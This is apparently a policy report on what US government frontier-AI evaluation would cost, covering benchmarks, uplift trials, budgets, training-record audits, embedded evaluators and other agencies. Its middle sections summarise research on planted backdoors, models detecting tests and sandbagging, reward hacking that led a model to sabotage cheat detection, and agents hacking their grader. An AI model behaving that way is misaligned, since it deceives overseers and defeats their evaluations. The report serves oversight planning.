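Tests become less useful as models improve. CAISI's three sets of school mathematics problems no longer distinguish between the leading models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same problem with much harder material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just expanded its collection of software tasks when the best models came close to solving nearly all of them. It now needs longer tasks, which take longer to write and check.

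Building VCT, a biology benchmark that tests virology troubleshooting, cost an estimated $0.4 million, and building LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research more broadly, cost $2.9 million, according to METR (2026). An evaluator can run a finished benchmark on any number of later models, which spreads the cost. But METR points out that models often outperform human experts within months, after which the benchmark can't rule out a danger.

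Many tests also need a human comparison group, since a score means little unless the tester knows how well people do. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or as much as 568 hours in total. Longer tasks cost much more. If two specialists each attempted 50 new tasks lasting 32 hours, they would work 3,200 hours in total. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000 before any model was tested.

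### Volunteers, red-teamers and secure facilities

An uplift trial is the most expensive single item with a published price. METR reported that one such trial, by the research group Active Site, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In summer 2025 Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave half of them access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted basic laboratory work related to reconstructing a virus. The AI group did better at some steps, but the models had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks.

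Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, so trials like this are too slow to run before every launch. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, because adding another model is simple once the volunteers are in place. A cost of $1.9 million spread over four models is less than $500,000 per model. Trials with teams of experts would be harder, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is harder to define.

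There is no comparable published price for an expert red-teaming exercise. The Institute for Progress estimates that a federal AI scientist costs $350,000 a year, or about $29,000 a month. At that rate, four red-teamers working for one month would cost about $117,000. Outside specialists could charge more, particularly in biology and cyberattack.

Cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models try to break into, are cheap to reuse but take skilled people to build. The machines also have to stay stable through attempts that can last for hours or days. Classified work also requires cleared staff, separate computers and approved rooms. Even without classified material, an evaluator has to limit who knows about an unreleased model. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved can discuss a model, using a codename. These limits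 make it harder to move people between projects when a developer decides to launch earlier than planned.

### What free access covers

Companies often pay for the tokens used to evaluate their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and tokens for its evaluations and research. CAISI probably gets similar terms for unreleased models, which have no list price. CAISI has to provide its own computing for open-weight models, as it did when it rented chips to run GLM-5.2.

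METR depends on donations to pay for testers, tests and volunteers, which free model access doesn't cover. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits its recruiting, especially now that AI companies pay so much. She also lists free model access among incentives that could conflict with METR's independence. A company that pays for the tokens can limit how many the evaluator uses, and on a hard test a lower limit tends to make the model look safer.

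### NIST's cost per published report

In its FY2027 budget request, NIST forecasts how many evaluation reports on frontier models CAISI would publish each year, with and without the $16 million increase. The averages below assume that CAISI's budget stays at $27 million with the increase and at its $11 million base without it.

| Fiscal year | Reports on $11 million | Average | Reports on $27 million | Average | Cost of each added report |
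|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2027 | 4 | $2.75 million | 8 | $3.38 million | $4.0 million |
| FY2028 | 4 | $2.75 million | 10 | $2.70 million | $2.7 million |
| FY2029 to FY2031, each year | 5 | $2.20 million | 12 | $2.25 million | $2.3 million |

In FY2027, the $16 million increase would pay for four more reports, at $4 million each. From FY2029, it would pay for seven more a year, at about $2.3 million each, because NIST expects the larger office to work faster. The first-year figure therefore overstates the later cost per report by about 75%. Over five years, CAISI would publish 31 more reports for $80 million, or about $2.6 million each.

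CAISI publishes only a fraction of the evaluations it completes, so none of these averages is the price of testing a model. If it completes five evaluations for every one it publishes, four reports a year mean 20 evaluations, and the average falls from $2.75 million to $550,000. The cost per published report also depends on what officials allow CAISI to publish. If the White House blocked two of the four reports, that figure would double, although the testing would cost the same.

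Even $550,000 overstates what an evaluation costs, because the same budget also pays for research, guidelines and standards. In 2026, NIST also announced a research agreement between CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined, and an arrangement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems. A count of reports on frontier models would not include any of that work.

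Reports also vary a lot in size. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 counts as one report, and the much narrower assessment of Kimi K3 presumably does too. CAISI published five reports in FY2026, and NIST forecasts four for FY2027 without a funding increase. The lower forecast makes sense because CAISI's modernization loan ended with FY2026, which suggests that four is a realistic number for the smaller budget rather than a threat meant to win more money.

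### What the $16 million would buy

Just under a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits for new staff. The table below groups all the spending categories in NIST's request.

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.08 million | 32% |
| Outside contractors, grants and services from other agencies | $6.50 million | 41% |
| Equipment, its upkeep, communications and utilities | $4.09 million | 25% |
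| Supplies, travel, printing and shipping | $0.38 million | 2% |

The largest share would go to people and organizations outside NIST. It includes $2.96 million for research and development contracts, enough for one benchmark as expensive as LAB-Bench, or for one laboratory trial and two benchmarks as cheap as VCT. CAISI could also use contractors as red-teamers. NIST doesn't break the contracts down by project, so Congress can't tell from the request whether the money would fund any uplift trials.

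The $4.09 million for equipment and related costs could cover many model runs, but the request has no separate line for tokens or cloud computing. The request also adds no money for rent or buildings, so CAISI would have to fit the new staff and any secure rooms into space NIST already has, or use another agency's.

### Testing every major release for a year

An estimate for a full year starts with the number of models. The 12 models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were all OpenAI and Anthropic releases from April 2025 to April 2026. Three were versions specialized for programming, which leaves nine others. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also have agreements with CAISI, and CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. If each of those six companies released one major model a year, CAISI would have 15 to test, including the nine from OpenAI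 and Anthropic. If each released four and CAISI included the programming versions, it would have 36.

The low case for the cost of running each model uses the same seven benchmarks as McFadyen and colleagues. Five attempts at each of the 470 tasks make 2,350 attempts, which cost $23,500 at AISI's average of $10 each. The high case uses AISI's maximum of $60 per attempt, or $141,000 in total, because newer models can be more expensive. EarthVerse lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30. The high case also adds 90 very long attempts at MirrorCode's top price of $2,600 each, which brings the total to $375,000 per model.

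Staff time covers preparation, red-teaming, reading the logs, analysis and writing. In the low case, six people work for a month, about as long as CAISI took to test GLM-5.2 and publish the results. In the high case, ten people work for three months. Both cases use the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person per year. The costs for secure facilities and cyber ranges are guesses, since evaluators don't publish what they spend on them.

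| Item | Low case | High case | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | 15 releases at $23,500 | 36 releases at $375,000 | $0.4 million | $13.5 million |
| Staff | 6 person-months per release | 30 person-months per release | $2.6 million | $31.5 million |
| New benchmarks | Two at $0.4 million | Two at $2.9 million | $0.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Human trials | One at $1.9 million | Four at $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $7.6 million |
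| Secure facilities and cyber ranges | Assumed | Assumed | $0.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | | | $6.2 million | $63.4 million |

The total is about $410,000 per release in the low case and $1.76 million in the high case. The low case needs the equivalent of seven or eight full-time testers and the high case needs 90, about three times CAISI's whole staff. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year", which fits the low case better.

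The low case would fit within CAISI's existing $11 million base, with almost $5 million left for standards and research. But a small team would spend only one month on each model, and just one group of volunteers a year would test whether any model helps people do dangerous laboratory work.

Staff time per release affects the total cost most. The next table shows how much the annual cost rises when one assumption goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their midpoints.

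| Assumption | Increase in the annual total |
|---|---|
| Staff time per release | $17.9 million |
| Number of releases | $15.2 million |
| Cost of running each model | $9.0 million |
| Number of human trials | $5.7 million |
| Cost of new benchmarks | $5.0 million |
| Secure facilities and cyber ranges | $4.5 million |

Free access to the American models would save about $0.3 million (5% of the total) in the low case and $9 million (14%) in the high case. This would help, but the government would still have to pay most of the cost even if developers paid for every token.

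### Longer tasks and faster releases

Running costs could grow quickly as models take on longer work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a skilled person an hour costs an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work costs billions. The institute fitted a power law to this relationship,

tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If evaluators lengthened their tasks at that pace, the tasks would be nearly six times as long after a year and need 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens. At constant prices, the low total would rise from $6.2 million to between $7 million and $8 million. The high total would rise from $63 million to between $97 million and $129 million, and tokens would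 replace staff as the largest expense.

Constant prices are a pessimistic assumption, since the cost of a given level of ability tends to fall soon after a model first reaches it. The cost of the newest abilities may not fall in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the limit of its ability divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If this cost is rising, he argues, results on the longest tasks may show what is possible but not what is practical. That is a good reason for a business to ignore those results, but a weaker one for a national security tester, because a foreign government can afford a $2,600 attack today and criminals may be able to afford one when prices fall.

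AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, which would save a lot of money if it worked. Its evidence so far comes from hacking and software tasks, where a model can check its own work as it goes. The method might not work in biology, where checking an answer requires doing the experiment.

If the number of releases doubled and nothing else changed, the low total would rise by about half, to $9.2 million, and the high total by about 70%, to $108 million. Most of the extra money would go to staff. CAISI can't hire and train testers as quickly as a developer can release another version of a model.

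CAISI could reduce the cost by giving only some models the longer evaluation. If six of the 36 releases in the high case got the longer evaluation and the other 30 got the short one, the total would fall from $63 million to about $32 million. But the testers would have to choose the six before they knew the results, and they could give the short evaluation to a dangerous model because it looked like a minor update.

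## What would it take to examine training as well as finished models?

An examiner who can see how a developer made a model can find things that tests of the finished model miss, such as planted backdoors, badly designed rewards and dangerous abilities that the company already uses in-house. Training records could also help CAISI decide which releases need a long evaluation, since a developer's logs show whether a "minor update" took a day of extra training or two months. CAISI would need a legal right to regular access to this material, which it doesn't have, and people who can judge it. A team of six at each of five developers would cost about $16.5 million a year, roughly the increase NIST has requested for CAISI.

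### What tests of a finished model miss

Testers can only check the situations they think of, and a backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the phrase that triggers it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of several sizes with just 250 malicious documents. The models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have almost no chance of finding it, while someone with the training data could at least search for odd repeated text. The largest of these models had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so the 250 figure may not apply to frontier models.

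Models can also recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Its successors are probably better at this.

A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some imitated a weaker model so well that questioning them revealed nothing. Training the models a little further worked better, and a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden ability. But the extra training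 sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

### What training records can reveal

**Training data.** An examiner can search the data for test questions and for dangerous material that the developer meant to filter out. Reading the data isn't always enough, because models now write a lot of it and can pass on traits that don't show in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that favored owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favor owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models came from the same starting network, so an examiner needs records of which model wrote which data.

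Intermediate versions of a model, saved during training, show when a behavior began. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming problems where cheating was rewarded. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. In about 12% of attempts, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks. An evaluator who tested only the finished model, and only in conversation, could have missed the problem, while tests of earlier versions would have shown it starting.

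**Reward design.** During training, a program or another model grades each attempt, and the network learns whatever earns a good grade. A training grader that counted a crashed server as a successful hack, as CAISI's scoring program once did, would teach a model to crash servers. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. An examiner with the grader's code and a sample of highly rated attempts could look for habits that could lead to such an incident.

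**Computing logs.** These show how much training took place. The number of operations in a run is roughly

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time.

A run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40% of that peak for 90 days, would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would pass 10²⁶ after 29 days. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, including later training of the same model. If the chips did far more work than the declared runs and customer traffic can explain, the examiner has reason to ask about an undeclared run.

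**Internal test results.** Developers publish long safety reports but decide what goes into them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) argues that a report's length therefore doesn't show how complete it is. An examiner with the full list of tests could check how many the developer ran and whether it published only the reassuring ones.

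**Security arrangements.** A thief who copies the weights can remove every safeguard, so safeguard test results hold only while the weights stay private. An examiner would check who can copy the weights, whether the company logs each access, and whether AI agents inside the company can reach them.

### Levels of access

An examiner's access can range from using a customer account to working on site at the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The table below sorts examinations by what the examiner can see.

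| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | What customers can get from the model, and how well its safeguards hold | What it could do without safeguards |
| Use without safeguards, with the model's reasoning visible | Abilities closer to the model's maximum | Whether it has a backdoor or is underperforming on purpose |
| Permission to train it further | Some hidden abilities, and how easily others could remove the safeguards | Where those abilities came from |
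| Weights and internal activity | Signs of aims that the model doesn't reveal in its answers | What the signs mean, in many cases, or what other versions exist |
| Company records | Data sources, rewards, earlier versions, total computing and unpublished results | Anything the company failed to record or left out |
| A place inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the records | What happens in teams the examiner doesn't visit |

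The best direct comparison of these levels comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model with a hidden aim, to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams and one artificial model are thin evidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Still, it supports giving examiners more access than a customer has.

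CAISI can study the internals of Chinese open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but it has no training records for them, and no American law could make the company let inspectors into its Beijing offices.

### An examination at three points

Before a large run, the developer has a plan but no model. The examiner would review the planned data sources and filters, the proposed rewards, the computing budget and the security plan. The developer would also use results from smaller models to write down what it expects the new model to be able to do, and say which results would make it stop training. A large gap between this forecast and the later results would suggest that the developer doesn't fully understand what it is making. This stage needs no access to a model and could take a few people a couple of weeks.

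During the training run, the examiner would test saved versions of the model at agreed intervals with a short set of tasks, and read samples of the attempts that earned high rewards. Developers change their plans when something breaks, so the examiner would also need the record of changes. The developer doesn't have to stop training for this, because the tests can use a copy of the model. An order to stop would be far more expensive, and an examiner who wanted one would need strong evidence and legal authority.

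The present system most clearly lacks a check before internal use. Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets access before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, but by then the developer's own staff and agents may have used the model for months. The Obernolte–Trahan draft defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so any duty tied to deployment would also leave out internal use. During a pre-use check, the examiner would confirm that the version in use is the one the developer tested, and would look at what the model may change, who monitors it and whether it can influence its own successor's training.

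Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable model to help build later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says Anthropic is trying a voluntary period of 14 days. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so 14 days would be too short for a similar evaluation, but 60 would leave some time to correct problems. To confirm that a company had kept to the waiting period, outsiders would need logs of how its staff and agents used the model.

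### What CAISI's agreements allow

CAISI's agreements with the five developers are known to cover testing before and after release, joint research, access to models with reduced safeguards, and confidential sharing of results. In practice, access has sometimes gone a little further. In *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes access at various stages of a model's development, along with internal documents on how its safeguards worked and where they had failed.

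That is much more than a customer gets, but it concerns safeguards more than training. Public descriptions of the agreements don't mention training data, reward design, computing logs or any right to visit a company. NIST describes CAISI's role as "testing and collaborative research", which could include examining training records if a developer agreed to share them. CAISI can also make agreements with private evaluators, so it could ask a group such as METR for its findings, but METR would need the developer's consent to share anything confidential.

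### Law, staff and money

The hardest barrier for an agency to overcome is the lack of a legal right to examine training, because a developer can decline. Most bills would only partly fix this. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have CAISI work from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and from the reports of licensed private auditors, so the office would learn about training secondhand. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal evaluation program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill but objects that it doesn't require developers to disclose anything before training begins or before internal use. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that without such a requirement, the government can't know with confidence what abilities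 companies are creating.

The staffing barrier would remain after Congress passed such a law. Almost everyone who has managed a frontier training run works for a company that CAISI would examine. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Even experienced examiners would have no settled procedure to follow. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". An examiner can find an obvious mistake in a reward program, but nobody can yet say how many such mistakes make a run unsafe.

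Lack of money is the easiest of these barriers to remove. The sums needed are small by federal standards, and reading records costs much less than running long tests. But a larger appropriation would not give the government access to developers' logs, and hiring people who understand them would take time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the idea, and about a month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work.

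Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work of its own.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can redact much of the evidence. On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions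 about risk and to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But readers can't check its reasoning, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Federal examiners could improve on this by showing the full evidence privately to other officials or a congressional committee and publishing a shorter version. But the White House has told CAISI to pause publication once before, so the public might see even less than METR was able to publish.

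Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This last objection is the most serious because a larger team or stricter ethics rules would not resolve it, though a statute would.

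Amodei now wants legislation, and his outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, licensed private organizations or both would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so requiring embedded evaluators would disrupt its competitors more.

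Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, although he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. He also thinks the government should be able to block a model, but expects disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is immature. Evaluators who had watched the training would at least give officials better evidence for those decisions.

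Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes". According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If that delay applied to the evaluators and Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would arrive in mid-2028. METR's team arrived within about five weeks of Amodei's essay because METR already employed the staff and Anthropic wanted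 them there.

### Nuclear plants and banks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and nuclear inspectors are another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant for decades. Its regulations (10 CFR 50.70) give them "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular systems, so the residents don't need expertise in every system.

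Large banks have many more examiners. In May 2012, the New York Times reported that about 70 people from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and about 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. Federal law lets national bank examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs, but the regulators had nobody stationed in the chief investment office, which lost about $6 billion that year on complex trades. Examiners at an AI company could make the same mistake if they sat with the safety team while a different team designed the rewards used in training.

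METR's arrangement copies the access that nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have but not their authority, and the comparison would still be imperfect if Congress supplied that authority. A nuclear inspector checks a plant that changes slowly against its license and detailed technical specifications. Two inspectors per site can be enough because those rules already settle much of what they would otherwise have to judge. Bank examiners similarly have accounting rules and capital requirements to apply. AI developers change their training methods from month to month, and no federal standard defines a safe training run.

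Trade secrets are also a bigger problem in AI. Regulators rotate inspectors so that they don't grow too friendly with the people they inspect, but an examiner reassigned from OpenAI to Google DeepMind would know training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for. The government could keep examiners at one company for longer, which protects the secrets but gives friendships more time to form. Or it could ban examiners from joining a rival for a year or two, which would make recruiting harder.

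### Five resident teams

This estimate covers the five developers with CAISI agreements. The basic team is METR's six people: a leader and five specialists, one each in training data, rewards and training methods, capability testing, model internals, and computing and security. A central office, with one person for every three residents, compares findings across companies, reviews reports and fills in for absent colleagues. Each person costs $350,000 a year, the Institute for Progress's figure.

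| Residents per developer | Basis | Residents | Central staff | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minimum at a nuclear plant | 10 | 3 | $4.6 million |
| 6 | METR's team at Anthropic | 30 | 10 | $14.0 million |
| 12 | Two people in each role | 60 | 20 | $28.0 million |
| 110 | JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | 550 | 183 | $256.6 million |

Secure computers and rooms would add an assumed $500,000 per developer for the six-person teams and $1 million per developer for the larger ones, bringing the totals to $16.5 million and $33 million. The smaller program would need 40 people, more than CAISI's current staff, and the larger one would cost more than the $27 million the president has requested for the whole office. Neither total includes the cost of testing finished models.

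A team of six could read records and follow one or two large runs. It would struggle if a developer trained several models at once, and a single resignation could leave nobody on the team who understood the reward programs. A team of twelve would be safer, but CAISI might not find 80 suitable people at any salary it can pay. If the $350,000 is based on the top ordinary federal salary of $195,200, raising everyone's pay to $300,000 would add $4.2 million to the smaller program and $8.4 million to the larger one, before benefits.

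Each additional developer would add about $3.3 million a year for six resident examiners. Congress could start with two companies, for about $6.6 million a year, and use the first year to learn which records are worth reading. It would have to choose the companies carefully, because a developer with examiners in its offices would complain, with some justification, that its rivals had none.

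## What can other federal agencies contribute?

Larger agencies already have some of the people and equipment that CAISI lacks. The NSA employs hackers and codebreakers, and the Energy Department's laboratories have weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest computers. Neither agency publishes what it spends on testing AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has new testing duties but a much smaller staff than it had in early 2025. The Defense Department mainly tests what it buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand company records but doesn't test models for dangerous abilities.

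### The National Security Agency

The NSA is building the classified hacking benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered". The agency's AI Security Center probably does much of the technical work and also works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directed the center to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships could include joint red-teaming exercises, help with vetting staff and work on securing data centers.

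In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Stronger evidence of the NSA's influence had emerged by December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It did not name the models or explain what legal power the administration used. If the account is right, developers have less freedom to refuse than the text of Executive Order 14409 suggests.

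VandeHei also described a case that called for the NSA's expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Few people outside the NSA could judge how serious such a finding is, or how much a foreign government would gain by stealing it. But CAISI has tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off, so VandeHei goes too far in concluding that no federal agency besides the NSA has the skills and staff to red-team the best models.

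Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters site in Maryland, but the number who test AI is secret. In May 2026, a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips was hampering the NSA, the CIA and other agencies in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones, so a cloud company can't simply reassign its chips to them. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 for a time because of the Commerce Department's export-control dispute with Anthropic.

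### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons, and they have classified facilities and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The department's laboratories were also the first to run frontier models on classified systems, as Horizon notes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, has tested Anthropic's models for weapons knowledge since 2024. It also helped the company build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones about power or medicine.

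Much of what scientists know about weapon design is classified, so a tester without a security clearance often can't tell whether a model's answer is correct. Laboratory scientists could also grade the kind of biology answers that CAISI left unchecked in its GLM-5.2 assessment and test some of the described steps in the lab.

Executive Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no task, but under NSPM-11 the department is to support new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, along with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, could evaluate AI for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

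The closest budget figure is the $1.2 billion requested for AI in FY2027. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) describes the money as focused on improving energy systems, along with supporting seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Evaluators could use those machines, but the figure doesn't show that anyone has reserved time for them.

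The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would bar national intelligence money from any laboratory that admits people from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran. The laboratories do a lot of open science with foreign researchers, so some might have to choose between admitting visitors from those countries and receiving money for intelligence work, which could include classified AI testing.

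### CISA

CISA defends civilian government networks and advises the owners of power plants, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Its National Risk Management Center assesses the risks AI poses to infrastructure, and another CISA group works with AI companies on cyber defense. These staff know which old and poorly protected systems are still in use, so they could help testers choose realistic targets. A model's score on a browser flaw, for example, may be weak evidence of whether it could shut down a water utility.

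CISA is in poor shape to take this on. Besides losing about a third of its staff, it has had no Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump returned to office, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University. The center also says the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. By June 2026 CISA was on its third acting director. Its budget was about $3 billion before the recent cuts, with no published figure for AI testing.

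### The Defense Department

Apart from the NSA, the Defense Department is mainly interested in models it wants to use. Its Chief Digital and AI Office leads that effort, and its research agency, DARPA, funds work on making AI systems robust and controllable. The FY2026 defense policy act also requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). NSPM-11 calls for testing and verification of AI systems across the defense and intelligence agencies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

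The Pentagon's capacity for this testing is doubtful. In a study of the military AI business, the Brennan Center says the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide testing and evaluation of major weapons systems. The center also questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs from companies that treat their systems as proprietary.

The Defense Department could use its buying power to make access for testers a condition of its contracts. A bipartisan Senate bill would use some of this leverage by directing the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But the bill concerns commercial models already in use, so it would do little for testing before release. Pressure through contracts can also lead to lawsuits. When Anthropic refused to relax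 limits on military uses of its models, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, the company sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about a product's safety. Unlike CAISI, it can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions, and it has used this power on AI developers since 2023. In July 2023 it asked OpenAI how it trained its models, where the data came from and how it assessed risks before release. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

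These questions overlap with a training process assessment, but the FTC investigates harm to consumers and misleading statements, so it would have trouble justifying an inquiry into a model that a company used only in-house and said nothing about. Its investigations can take years, and confidentiality rules limit what it can pass to CAISI, which is not a law enforcement agency. The commission had few technologists in FY2025 and about $426 million for all its work, including antitrust cases. It could catch a developer that lied about its safety tests, but would need another agency's testers to find out what the model can do.

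### Why nobody can add up the spending

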